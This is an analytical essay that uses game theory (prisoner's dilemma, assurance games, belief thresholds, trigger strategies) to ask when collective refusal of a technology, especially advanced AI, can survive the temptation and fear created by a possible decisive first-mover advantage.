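# First-mover defection and the stability of collective refusal in technology races

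## What a refusal equilibrium is, and what would break it

Collective refusal occurs when several actors could each adopt a technology and none does. The actors may be states, companies or research groups, and the technology may be a weapon, a line of research or an AI system. They hold back because they expect to be worse off if everyone adopts it than if no one does. Whether such restraint can last is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The usual worry is that whoever adopts first may gain an advantage that the others cannot undo.

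*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, contains a typical case. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with the country's main rival over autonomous weapons. The minister's laboratories already fly prototype drones that can find and kill a target without human confirmation. If both states sign and enforce a strict limit, they keep rough military parity and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. If both go ahead with the weapons, they enter an expensive and dangerous arms race. But if the minister's state goes ahead while the rival keeps to the limit, it gains a decisive edge in the air. So even a minister who wants the limit and expects the rival to respect it may reconsider. Going ahead would be a first-mover defection, the first adoption that breaks a collective refusal. A state's abstention counts as refusal only if it could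 build such drones.

### Two tables

Game theorists describe a case like this by listing the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything that matters to the player, such as money, security and the risk of disaster. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by switching shops alone. The definition does not predict which shop they will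 choose.

A refusal equilibrium is a state in which every actor refuses the technology and none would gain by being the only one to adopt it. The phrase is descriptive rather than a standard term in game theory.

Four payoffs describe a game between two players in the same position. The sole adopter gets T, each player gets R when both refuse, each gets P when both adopt, and a player who refuses while the other adopts gets S. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. In the temptation case, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

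| Temptation case | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A adopts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual refusal is not an equilibrium, because A can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by adopting while B still refuses. If only B adopts, A can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by adopting too, so that is not an equilibrium either, and the same holds for B if only A adopts. Mutual adoption is the only equilibrium, because either side would drop from 1 to 0 by returning to refusal alone. Each side therefore gets 1, although each would get 3 if both refused.

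This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which T > R > P > S. Adopting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see what to do. Trust doesn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would refuse could adopt and get 5.

In the fear case, the technology endangers its owner too, so adopting alone yields only 2, and being left behind yields −8. R and P stay the same.

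| Fear case | B refuses | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | −8, 2 |
| **A adopts** | 2, −8 | 1, 1 |

If both players refuse, either one would fall from 3 to 2 by adopting alone, so all-refuse is an equilibrium. Outcomes with a single adopter are not equilibria, because the adopter would gain by returning to refusal (2 to 3) and the other player would gain by adopting (−8 to 1). Both adopting is also an equilibrium, since a player who returned to refusal alone would fall from 1 to −8. Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they refuse.

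Game theorists call this an assurance game. R is above T and P is above S, so refusing is the better choice only if one expects the other to refuse. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In a technology race the cooperative act is refusing a technology, but in other versions of the game it is adopting one. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) considers the adoption of a more secure version of the internet's routing protocol, which costs the first network money and gives it no protection until others join.

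Whether all-refuse is an equilibrium depends only on T, the payoff for racing while others refuse, and R, the payoff when everyone refuses. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. That case starts from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. They lower P, the payoff when everyone races, from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They then lower T from 4 to 3 because the winner may not end up dominating anyone. This makes T equal to R, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

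All-refuse meets Nash's definition of an equilibrium, but only just. A state in this position loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains by racing if its rival races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this ordering as a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is never worse and sometimes better. Any doubt about the rival therefore tips the choice towards racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attend only to the order of the numbers, and that order is what makes refusal fragile. A reliable refusal requires the payoff from racing alone (T) to be clearly below the payoff from mutual refusal (R).

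Real rivals also differ from each other. If A has the payoffs of the temptation case and B has those of the fear case, A adopts whatever B does. B would refuse if A did, but if it knows A's payoffs, it expects A to adopt and does the same, because adopting gives it 1 and refusing alone gives it −8. Joint refusal therefore fails even if only one actor is tempted. Roussel and colleagues find a different, lopsided outcome in their model of two states and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They call it Subversion, in which the leading state pauses for fear of catastrophe while the one behind sees a chance to overtake and races.

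### Three meanings of "unstable"

People who call collective refusal unstable may mean any of three things. The simplest is that refusal is not an equilibrium, as in the temptation case, so it can end even if nothing goes wrong. A promise to refrain changes nothing unless something else changes the payoffs, such as the prospect that others will later punish a breach.

A weaker claim is that refusal is an equilibrium that a small doubt or a single mistake can end. Suppose that in the fear case A thinks there is a one in five chance that B will adopt. Refusing is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0.8 on average, and adopting is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A adopts, although it likes mutual refusal best and thinks B will probably refuse. A's confidence that B will refuse is below its belief threshold, the lowest probability of B's refusal at which refusing is still the better choice for A.

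Refusal is much more stable in some assurance games. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game (they call it a trust dilemma), with illustrative payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With the same one-in-five doubt, refusing is worth 8 and adopting 1.8. Much of that stability depends on the assumption that being left behind is only one point worse than both sides racing. A government that feared subjugation might set S closer to −8.

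Doubt can also be self-reinforcing. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons, each knowing its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Nearly every possible government would prefer that neither armed, but a tiny fraction would arm regardless. That small risk is enough to make the most nervous of the other governments arm, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival and leads the next most nervous to arm, and so on. Under a condition on how inclinations are distributed, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium, however rare the aggressive governments are. The result requires inclinations to vary smoothly. If there are only a few distinct types of government and aggressors are sufficiently rare, the others have no reason to arm.

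Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments exchange non-binding messages. If the aggressive type is rare enough, this creates an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. The messages achieve nothing against a rival known to prefer arming in every case. So it matters in practice whether someone claims that a refusal would fail through fear or through temptation, because talk can prevent only the first kind of failure.

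The remaining claim is that refusal holds, perhaps for decades, and then fails because the technology has become cheaper or more powerful. In the fear case, if T rises from 2 to 4 while R stays at 3 and the other payoffs don't change, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* similarly describes the prisoner's dilemma as the extreme form of a stag hunt, in which hostility has made war the better choice whatever the other side does.

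*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more precise account of this drift. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that ends all profits. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves, moving forward as safety work catches up. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Pacing is looser than refusal, and the risk schedule is fixed within each game, so the model compares different worlds rather than following one world through time. Still, it suggests that firms holding back out of fear may stop if they come to think disaster is less likely. Breaking the restraint also becomes more attractive when a firm can hide its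 progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Decisive advantage

T does not show how long the gain lasts, which matters a great deal. A company that is first with a product may earn large profits until competitors copy it. A state with a new weapon may have a few years in which nobody can match it. Either gain could put T above R, but in both cases the others recover and can then retaliate. A decisive advantage is a lead that lets its holder keep the gain permanently, because the others can no longer catch up or retaliate.

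The term comes from "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). The sense used here is wider and includes a company that could permanently shut its rivals out of a market without ruling anyone. In both senses, the advantage is relative. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

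The deciding question is often whether any real technology would confer such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements by people who think that advanced AI would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of months could mean having far superhuman systems while rivals have roughly human-level ones. Katzke and Futerman write that a military lead of this kind would require a very rapid leap in capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains, and that the new capability would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear retaliation. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the need for a leap, arguing by analogy with historical cases. Katzke and Futerman grant that a front-runner could pull away gradually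 but think it less likely, because the losing states would see it coming and could intervene.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive lead may require being many steps ahead, and that rivals can narrow the gap by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. They concede that none of this is conclusive. A state's decision to defect may depend more on what it believes than on what is true, since a state that wrongly expects a permanent lead has the same reason to defect as one that is right.

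### What evidence can show

A formal model's conclusions follow from the payoffs it assumes, but the model cannot establish which payoffs a government or a company actually faces. As the examples above show, changing one number can greatly change the conclusion.

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher chooses the game by setting the payoffs. In each round of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe player (T) and 2 against another unsafe player (P), while a safe player earns 1 against another safe player (R) and 0.6 against an unsafe one (S). Unsafe development pays best whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. However, unsafe players also face a risk of ruin that builds up over the race. Two players who are always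 safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13 per cent. Such an experiment can show how people behave in a known game, but not whether a real race has the same structure.

Results from one game also transfer badly to another. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The players did not always defect, but Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. The same caution applies to a technology race in which one side could gain a decisive advantage, because there may be no second round.

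Historical cases have real stakes, but researchers cannot observe the payoffs directly. If no state builds a weapon for fifty years, the reason may be a sound refusal equilibrium, fear of punishment, or lack of interest. The reason for a breach can also be unclear, but records of what decision-makers expected of their rivals help. A decision to adopt suggests temptation if they expected their rivals to hold back, and fear if they expected them to go ahead soon.

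We can follow the conduct of AI companies almost as it happens, and much of the evidence is what their leaders say. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 several of them voiced support for slowing development at the frontier. R is above P in both tables, so a company's support for a common slowdown does not show whether it would keep to one.

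## Theory of a single decision: temptation, fear and shared danger

A decisive advantage gives an actor two separate reasons to break a collective refusal. It raises T, because the sole adopter keeps its gains for good, and this tempts even an actor that is certain of its rival's restraint. It also lowers S, because an actor that refuses while its rival adopts never regains its old position. Fear of that outcome affects only an actor that doubts its rival's restraint.

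The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), distinguished between defensive and offensive motives for defection by states. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, so governments with no wish to attack anyone can still end up in an arms race. In a stag hunt, players defect only to protect themselves, while the prisoner's dilemma adds an offensive motive. Later accounts sometimes leave out the stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) presents Jervis's security dilemma as a case in which each state has an incentive to arm whatever the others do. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but Jervis begins with the stag hunt.

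He also found a 1903 British army memorandum that ranks the payoffs of building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memorandum recommended that Britain build. Jervis notes that it left out the case where neither side built, which biased the whole analysis. Without a value for R, nobody could tell whether Britain would gain from joint restraint.

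### The belief threshold

Let p be the probability, in an actor's own estimate, that its rival will refuse. Refusing is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and adopting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Refusing is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The term R − T is what an actor gains by refusing alongside a rival that refuses. The term P − S is what it loses by refusing alone. Solving for p gives the belief threshold:

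p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the fear case, R − T is 3 − 2 = 1 and P − S is 1 − (−8) = 9, so the threshold is 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. An actor that is 85 per cent sure its rival will refuse expects 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × (−8) = 1.35 from refusing and 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.85 from adopting. It therefore adopts, and if its rival reasons the same way, both get 1 instead of 3.

Most of that comes from fear. If S were 0 instead of −8, the threshold would be only 0.5. Lowering S raises the threshold towards 1 but never to 1, so enough confidence can always sustain the refusal. But raising T can bring it to 1. In the fear case, the threshold is about 0.95 at T = 2.5 and exactly 1 at T = 3. Above T = 3, no amount of confidence is enough.

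Jervis does not use a formula, but his advice matches its terms. Cooperation becomes more likely if R or S rises, if T or P falls, or if each side grows more confident in the other. He gives most weight to S. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Jervis sees a disagreement about S in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

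A state with that sort of margin can also wait to see what its rival does before responding, because it can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent from a distance, while Austria, with strong powers on its borders, could not. A decisive advantage puts every rival in Austria's position, because by the time a breach is clear, it is too late to respond.

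One side may doubt even a rival that also prefers joint refusal because, Jervis suggests, the rival might misunderstand the situation, act on impulse, or distrust some third party. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because a rival that learns others suspect it has more reason to defect. Between states, leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a government may be right about its rival's present intentions and still worry about the next decade.

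Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states that restraint on AI is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The formula gives the level of confidence required, which depends heavily on what each side thinks it would suffer if it were wrong about the other.

### Danger shared by all

The main reason to think that T could be below R is that some technologies endanger everyone, including whoever adopts them.

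Suppose that a sole adopter gains V with probability 1 − q, and that with probability q there is a disaster in which every actor loses C. Set the value of mutual refusal at zero. Adopting alone is then worth (1 − q)V − qC, so refusal holds, against a rival certain to refuse, when

qC ≥ (1 − q)V.

With a 15 per cent chance of disaster, C has to be at least about 5.7 times V (0.85/0.15). The ratio changes quickly with q.

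| Chance of disaster (q) | Smallest loss that supports refusal (C as a multiple of V) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

These figures are only illustrative, because no one has measured q for a technology that does not exist yet, and V and C have no common unit. But the figures show that the possibility of a disaster for everyone is not enough by itself to deter a sole adopter. A one per cent risk is a deterrent only if the disaster is about a hundred times as bad as success is good. A decisive advantage also increases V, which makes this condition harder to meet.

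C includes only the loss that the adopter would bear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes companies that deploy AI agents without checking the agents' work, keep the profits and leave society with the systemic risk. A company cannot lose much more than its own value, so it may count only a small part of the losses from a general disaster. A government has more to lose, though it too may ignore harm abroad.

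Shared danger also deters less once a rival has adopted. The first adopter raises the risk of disaster from zero to 15 per cent. If a second adopter brings an independent risk of the same size, the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28 per cent. The second adopter adds only about 13 points because, in some of the cases where it would cause a disaster, the first adopter would have caused one anyway.

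The second adopter has a motive that the first did not, which is to avoid living under a rival's decisive advantage. Let L be the loss from that outcome, and assume that if both adopt safely they end up level and neither gains. An actor that stays out then faces an expected loss of 0.15C + 0.85L, while one that also adopts faces about 0.28C. Adopting is better unless C is more than about 6.7 times L.

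If V and L are equal, the actor is in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 5.7V and in an assurance game when C is between 5.7V and 6.7V. Above 6.7V, it is better off refusing whatever its rival does. If being dominated by a rival is instead three times as bad as dominating the rival is good, the assurance game extends to C = 20V. The belief threshold is then about 0.97 when C is 6V, 0.66 when it is 10V, and 0.31 when it is 15V. Two governments could therefore agree that they are in an assurance game and still disagree widely about how much trust it requires.

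Assuming that the risks are independent could overstate or understate the danger a second adopter adds. The second adopter adds little or no danger if all developers share the same technical flaw, but can add a great deal if rivalry makes both sides careless. Even if a race raises each project's risk only from 15 to a little over 16 per cent, the second adopter adds more danger than the first. At 25 per cent each, the total risk reaches about 44 per cent.

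Even when a race is very dangerous, the danger doesn't always prevent defection. Jervis points out that if mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game can turn into Chicken, where T is still above R but S is now above P. Each side then wants to be the only adopter, but would hold back if it were sure that the other was going ahead. A state that moves first and makes clear that it will not stop can therefore expect its rival to hold back. Danger supports refusal only if it falls on an actor who adopts alone.

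### Models of a race to powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety competitors give up when nobody refuses to race. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

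A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity covers both temptation and fear because it is the difference in payoff between winning and losing to a rival.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is halved, both teams choose full safety.

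Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the runner-up knows the gap, Δ, between itself and the leader. To draw level with a leader whose safety level is s, it would have to lower its own to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays back only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety down to that level. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.3 has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A team that cannot see its rivals' capabilities sets its safety level against an average rival instead of a close one.

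For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everything is public. In the model, risk is always lowest when nobody knows any capabilities. But when enmity is low and precautions matter more than skill, the risk can be higher if each team knows only its own capability than if everything is public.

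This result concerns knowledge of how close a rival is to success, not whether it has held back. Proof that a rival is refusing raises p and supports refusal in an assurance game. Learning that the rival is only slightly behind can undermine refusal, and the same inspection might reveal both facts.

The model assigns 0 to both a disaster and a rival's success at full enmity, so nothing can be worse than losing to a bitter enemy. This limit matters for refusal, and Roussel and colleagues remove it in their two-state model. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the AI escapes control, both states get −C, and C can be greater than 1. Their model also includes the leader's head start in capability and technological uncertainty, σ, which sets how far luck can outweigh that head start.

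Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. A pausing state can still win, so a pause is less strict than refusal. Between equal rivals with σ = 0.1, racing against a pausing opponent raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. In a true refusal, racing would raise it from zero to near certainty. We therefore cannot assume that refusal would hold at the same levels of C at which a pause holds in this model.

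Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony each state pauses whatever the other does, and in Preemption both race. Trust is the assurance game, with both outcomes stable, and in Subversion only the laggard races. The formulas in their appendix give these boundaries:

| Situation | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Both racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
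| Equal rivals, winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, with a smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, with a head start of 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The two ranges overlap in the first three rows, where the overlap is the Trust world, but the last row has a gap between them, which is Subversion. At C = 2, for example, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. It takes the risk, and the leader still prefers not to race in response.

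Equal rivals are in the Trust world at both C = 2 and C = 5. Their belief threshold is 0.79 at C = 2, so they need a good deal of confidence in each other, but it drops to 0.20 at C = 5.

The table also bears on a dispute about close races. Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption dominates when states are nearly level, because that is when cutting corners is most tempting. An article in Lawfare argues the reverse, that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition for a powerful military technology, since cooperation can keep the existing balance of power. The formulas partly support both views. Equal rivals can sustain a joint pause at a lower C than unequal ones, which favours the Lawfare view, but they can also stay locked in a race at a much higher C. Equality mainly makes the outcome depend on what each side expects of the other.

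The 15 per cent figure is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues place it between the median forecast of human extinction in surveys, often around 5 per cent, and the 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome reported in an older survey. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model represents the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. If that extra danger were 5 per cent, equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race would need C above 2.9, rather than 1.6, to sustain a joint pause.

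They also argue that governments are moving towards restraint because the perceived C is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes in several countries. This evidence concerns only C, and a government that sees more danger may also see a bigger prize. According to the Associated Press story *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", which in the model's terms means a W close to 1.

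### Which game is it?

Many public arguments for racing don't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a one-sided moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said of an agreement with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press. The first claim is that S is low, and the second is that p is low. Both could be true in an assurance game. To show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, one has to argue that a state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

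Arguments for the trust reading can have the same flaw. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt, where the stag is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the other's threat. That is a good reason to think R is high, but it doesn't show that R is higher than T.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs, or the possibility of a preemptive strike, makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. Shared danger thus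 has the same effect in his models as in the inequality above.

Katzke and Futerman argue that those dangers are large enough to make the race a trust dilemma. Rivals who see a decisive lead coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. An AI that improves fast enough to overpower every military would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if the probability of any of these is "non-negligible", the United States and China would both rather not build superintelligence.

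That conclusion needs more than a non-negligible probability, as the figure of 5.7 shows. It also depends on their assumption that states care above all about survival and do not seek hegemony, which makes V small and C enormous. But a decisive lead offers safety as well as dominance. A government that wants only security, and that takes seriously Jervis's point about a rival's future leaders, might value such a lead because it would end the threat for good. The argument from the danger of a coup has a similar weakness. A coup would be a disaster for a democracy, but the people deciding whether to race may expect to be the ones in control.

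Their example shows how fear can outweigh shared danger. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. Waiting therefore carries twice the risk of the worst outcome, so the United States builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. This result depends heavily on ranking the two outcomes equally. If Chinese dominance were only a third as bad as loss of control, and a Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, waiting would be the better choice.

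Katzke and Futerman also claim that verification could be far from perfect, because the critical probability falls as the gap between joint cooperation and joint defection widens. This holds if T and S stay fixed. In their table, R − P is 9 and the critical probability is only 0.11. But the payoffs T = 9, R = 10, P = 1 and S = −8 have the same gap and a critical probability of 0.9. Even when a race is much worse than joint refusal, the critical probability can be high if adopting alone is nearly as good as joint refusal, or if falling behind is much worse than racing.

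Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also favor restraint, which they call the rational choice for each state. For that to hold in a single decision, R must exceed T for both governments, and each government's confidence that the other will show restraint must exceed its belief threshold. If only the first condition holds, both governments would prefer joint restraint, but refusing may still be a mistake.

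Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge T partly by listing several catastrophes that a race makes more likely, including takeover by an uncontrolled AI, misuse of a controlled one, preventive war, and a gradual loss of human power. They argue that doubting one of these is little reason to doubt the rest, because they rest on different assumptions. Even small risks would add up. Five independent risks of 3 per cent each would give a combined risk of about 14 per cent.

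They also report the replies of supporters of racing, who argue that earlier AI would bring its benefits sooner and that research on controlling advanced AI may need advanced systems to study. Earlier benefits would make adopting more valuable, whether alone or together. If safety research does need advanced systems, a delay would improve safety less, which weakens the case that joint refusal is much better than a race.

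Their other argument, that winning might not be decisive, lowers T and should also raise S. They observe that losing is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate everyone and the losers may catch up in time. Doubt about decisive advantage therefore weakens both temptation and fear, and no other argument in this debate does so as directly. How far it lowers the threshold depends on whether it brings T clearly below R.

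We can use the belief threshold to compare the published payoffs, although most of these numbers are only meant to illustrate an order of preference.

| Payoffs | T | R | P | S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | None: racing always pays |
| Their revised version | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
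| The same, with S lowered to −8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | −8 | 0.53 |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals, C = 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.79 |
| The same, with C = 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.20 |

The two main criticisms of racing partly conflict. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe depend on the lead being decisive, because rivals would risk a war to stop such a lead, and an AI able to defeat every military would be the worst one to lose control of. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that the lead might not be decisive, the prize is smaller, but rivals also have less reason to attack, and an uncontrolled system might do less damage. Either argument alone could bring T below R, but someone who accepts both cannot subtract both effects in full from T, because the second argument removes some of the danger that the first relies on.

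## Theory of repeated play: when a breach can still be punished

Rivals in a technology race usually meet more than once. A state that builds a new weapon this year will face the same neighbours next year, and by then they may have built one too. An actor that expects this response may refuse to adopt a technology even in a prisoner's dilemma, where adopting is the better choice in any single round. But this works only if the first adopter doesn't gain an advantage so decisive that the others can no longer respond.

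### The trigger strategy

Suppose two players repeat the temptation case (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) every year, with no fixed end. Each values a point next year at δ times a point this year, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine today. The discount factor can also reflect the risk that the game stops. A player who doesn't mind waiting, but sees a one in ten chance each year that there will be no next round, also has a δ of 0.9.

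Both players use a trigger strategy, which means refusing until someone adopts and then adopting in return. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, they never go back to refusing. A player who keeps refusing gets R every year. A defector gets T in the first year and P in every later year. In a discounted average, the first year has a weight of 1 − δ and all later years together have a weight of δ, so refusal holds when

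R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the temptation case the limit is 2/4, or 0.5. A player with δ = 0.8 would average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 by defecting, which is less than the 3 it gets by refusing, so it refuses. A player with δ = 0.3 would average 3.8 by defecting, which is more than 3, so it defects.

The punishment needs no outside enforcer. Once a player expects its rival to adopt every year, its own best reply is to adopt, because it gets 1 instead of 0. However, the threat works only if the players don't know when the game will end. If both know which round is last, they will both adopt in it, because a breach there can't be punished later. A breach in the round before can't be punished either, since both will adopt in the last round whatever happens. By the same reasoning, both will adopt in every earlier round.

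Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose each player chooses once, at the outset, between the grim trigger and adopting every year, with δ = 0.8. Two trigger players both keep refusing and average 3 each, while two adopters average 1 each. If a trigger player meets an adopter, the trigger player averages 0.8 and the adopter 1.8. The trigger is therefore the better choice for a player who believes the chance that its rival is also using it is more than 0.2/(1.2 + 0.2), or one in seven.

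A grim trigger is dangerous if players can make mistakes, because one false alarm ends the refusal for good. Milder punishments work only if players are more patient. If both players adopt for three years after a breach and then return to refusing, δ must be at least 0.54; with two years, it must be at least 0.62. One year is never enough here, because the defector gains two points at once and loses only two a year later. Milder punishments also require both sides to be able to give up the technology again.

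Under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, almost any set of average payoffs that the game can produce is possible in equilibrium. The condition is that each player gets more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the temptation case, a player can always secure 1 by adopting. Permanent refusal, worth 3 each, is therefore possible, and so is taking turns as sole adopter, worth about 2.5 each.

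The theorem does not predict which of these will happen, and permanent mutual adoption is also an equilibrium. It also assumes that the same game repeats regardless of what anyone did in the last round, which is doubtful in a technology race.

### A breach that ends the game

Suppose now that a defection might be decisive. The defector gets T for one year, as before. After that, with probability w, it holds a permanent advantage worth D a year. With probability 1 − w the others catch up and everyone gets P. Refusal then needs

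R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ(wD + (1 − w)P).

With D = 11 and the other payoffs of the temptation case, the required discount factor is 2/(4 − 10w).

| Chance that a breach is decisive (w) | Lowest δ that sustains refusal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | None below 1 |

At w = 0.2, the defector expects 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3 in each year after its breach, the same as it would have received by refusing, and it also has the 5 from the first year. The threat of punishment still exists, but on average it no longer leaves the defector worse off than refusing. The core of the argument that refusal is unstable is that a decisive breach leaves the others no later chance to punish it.

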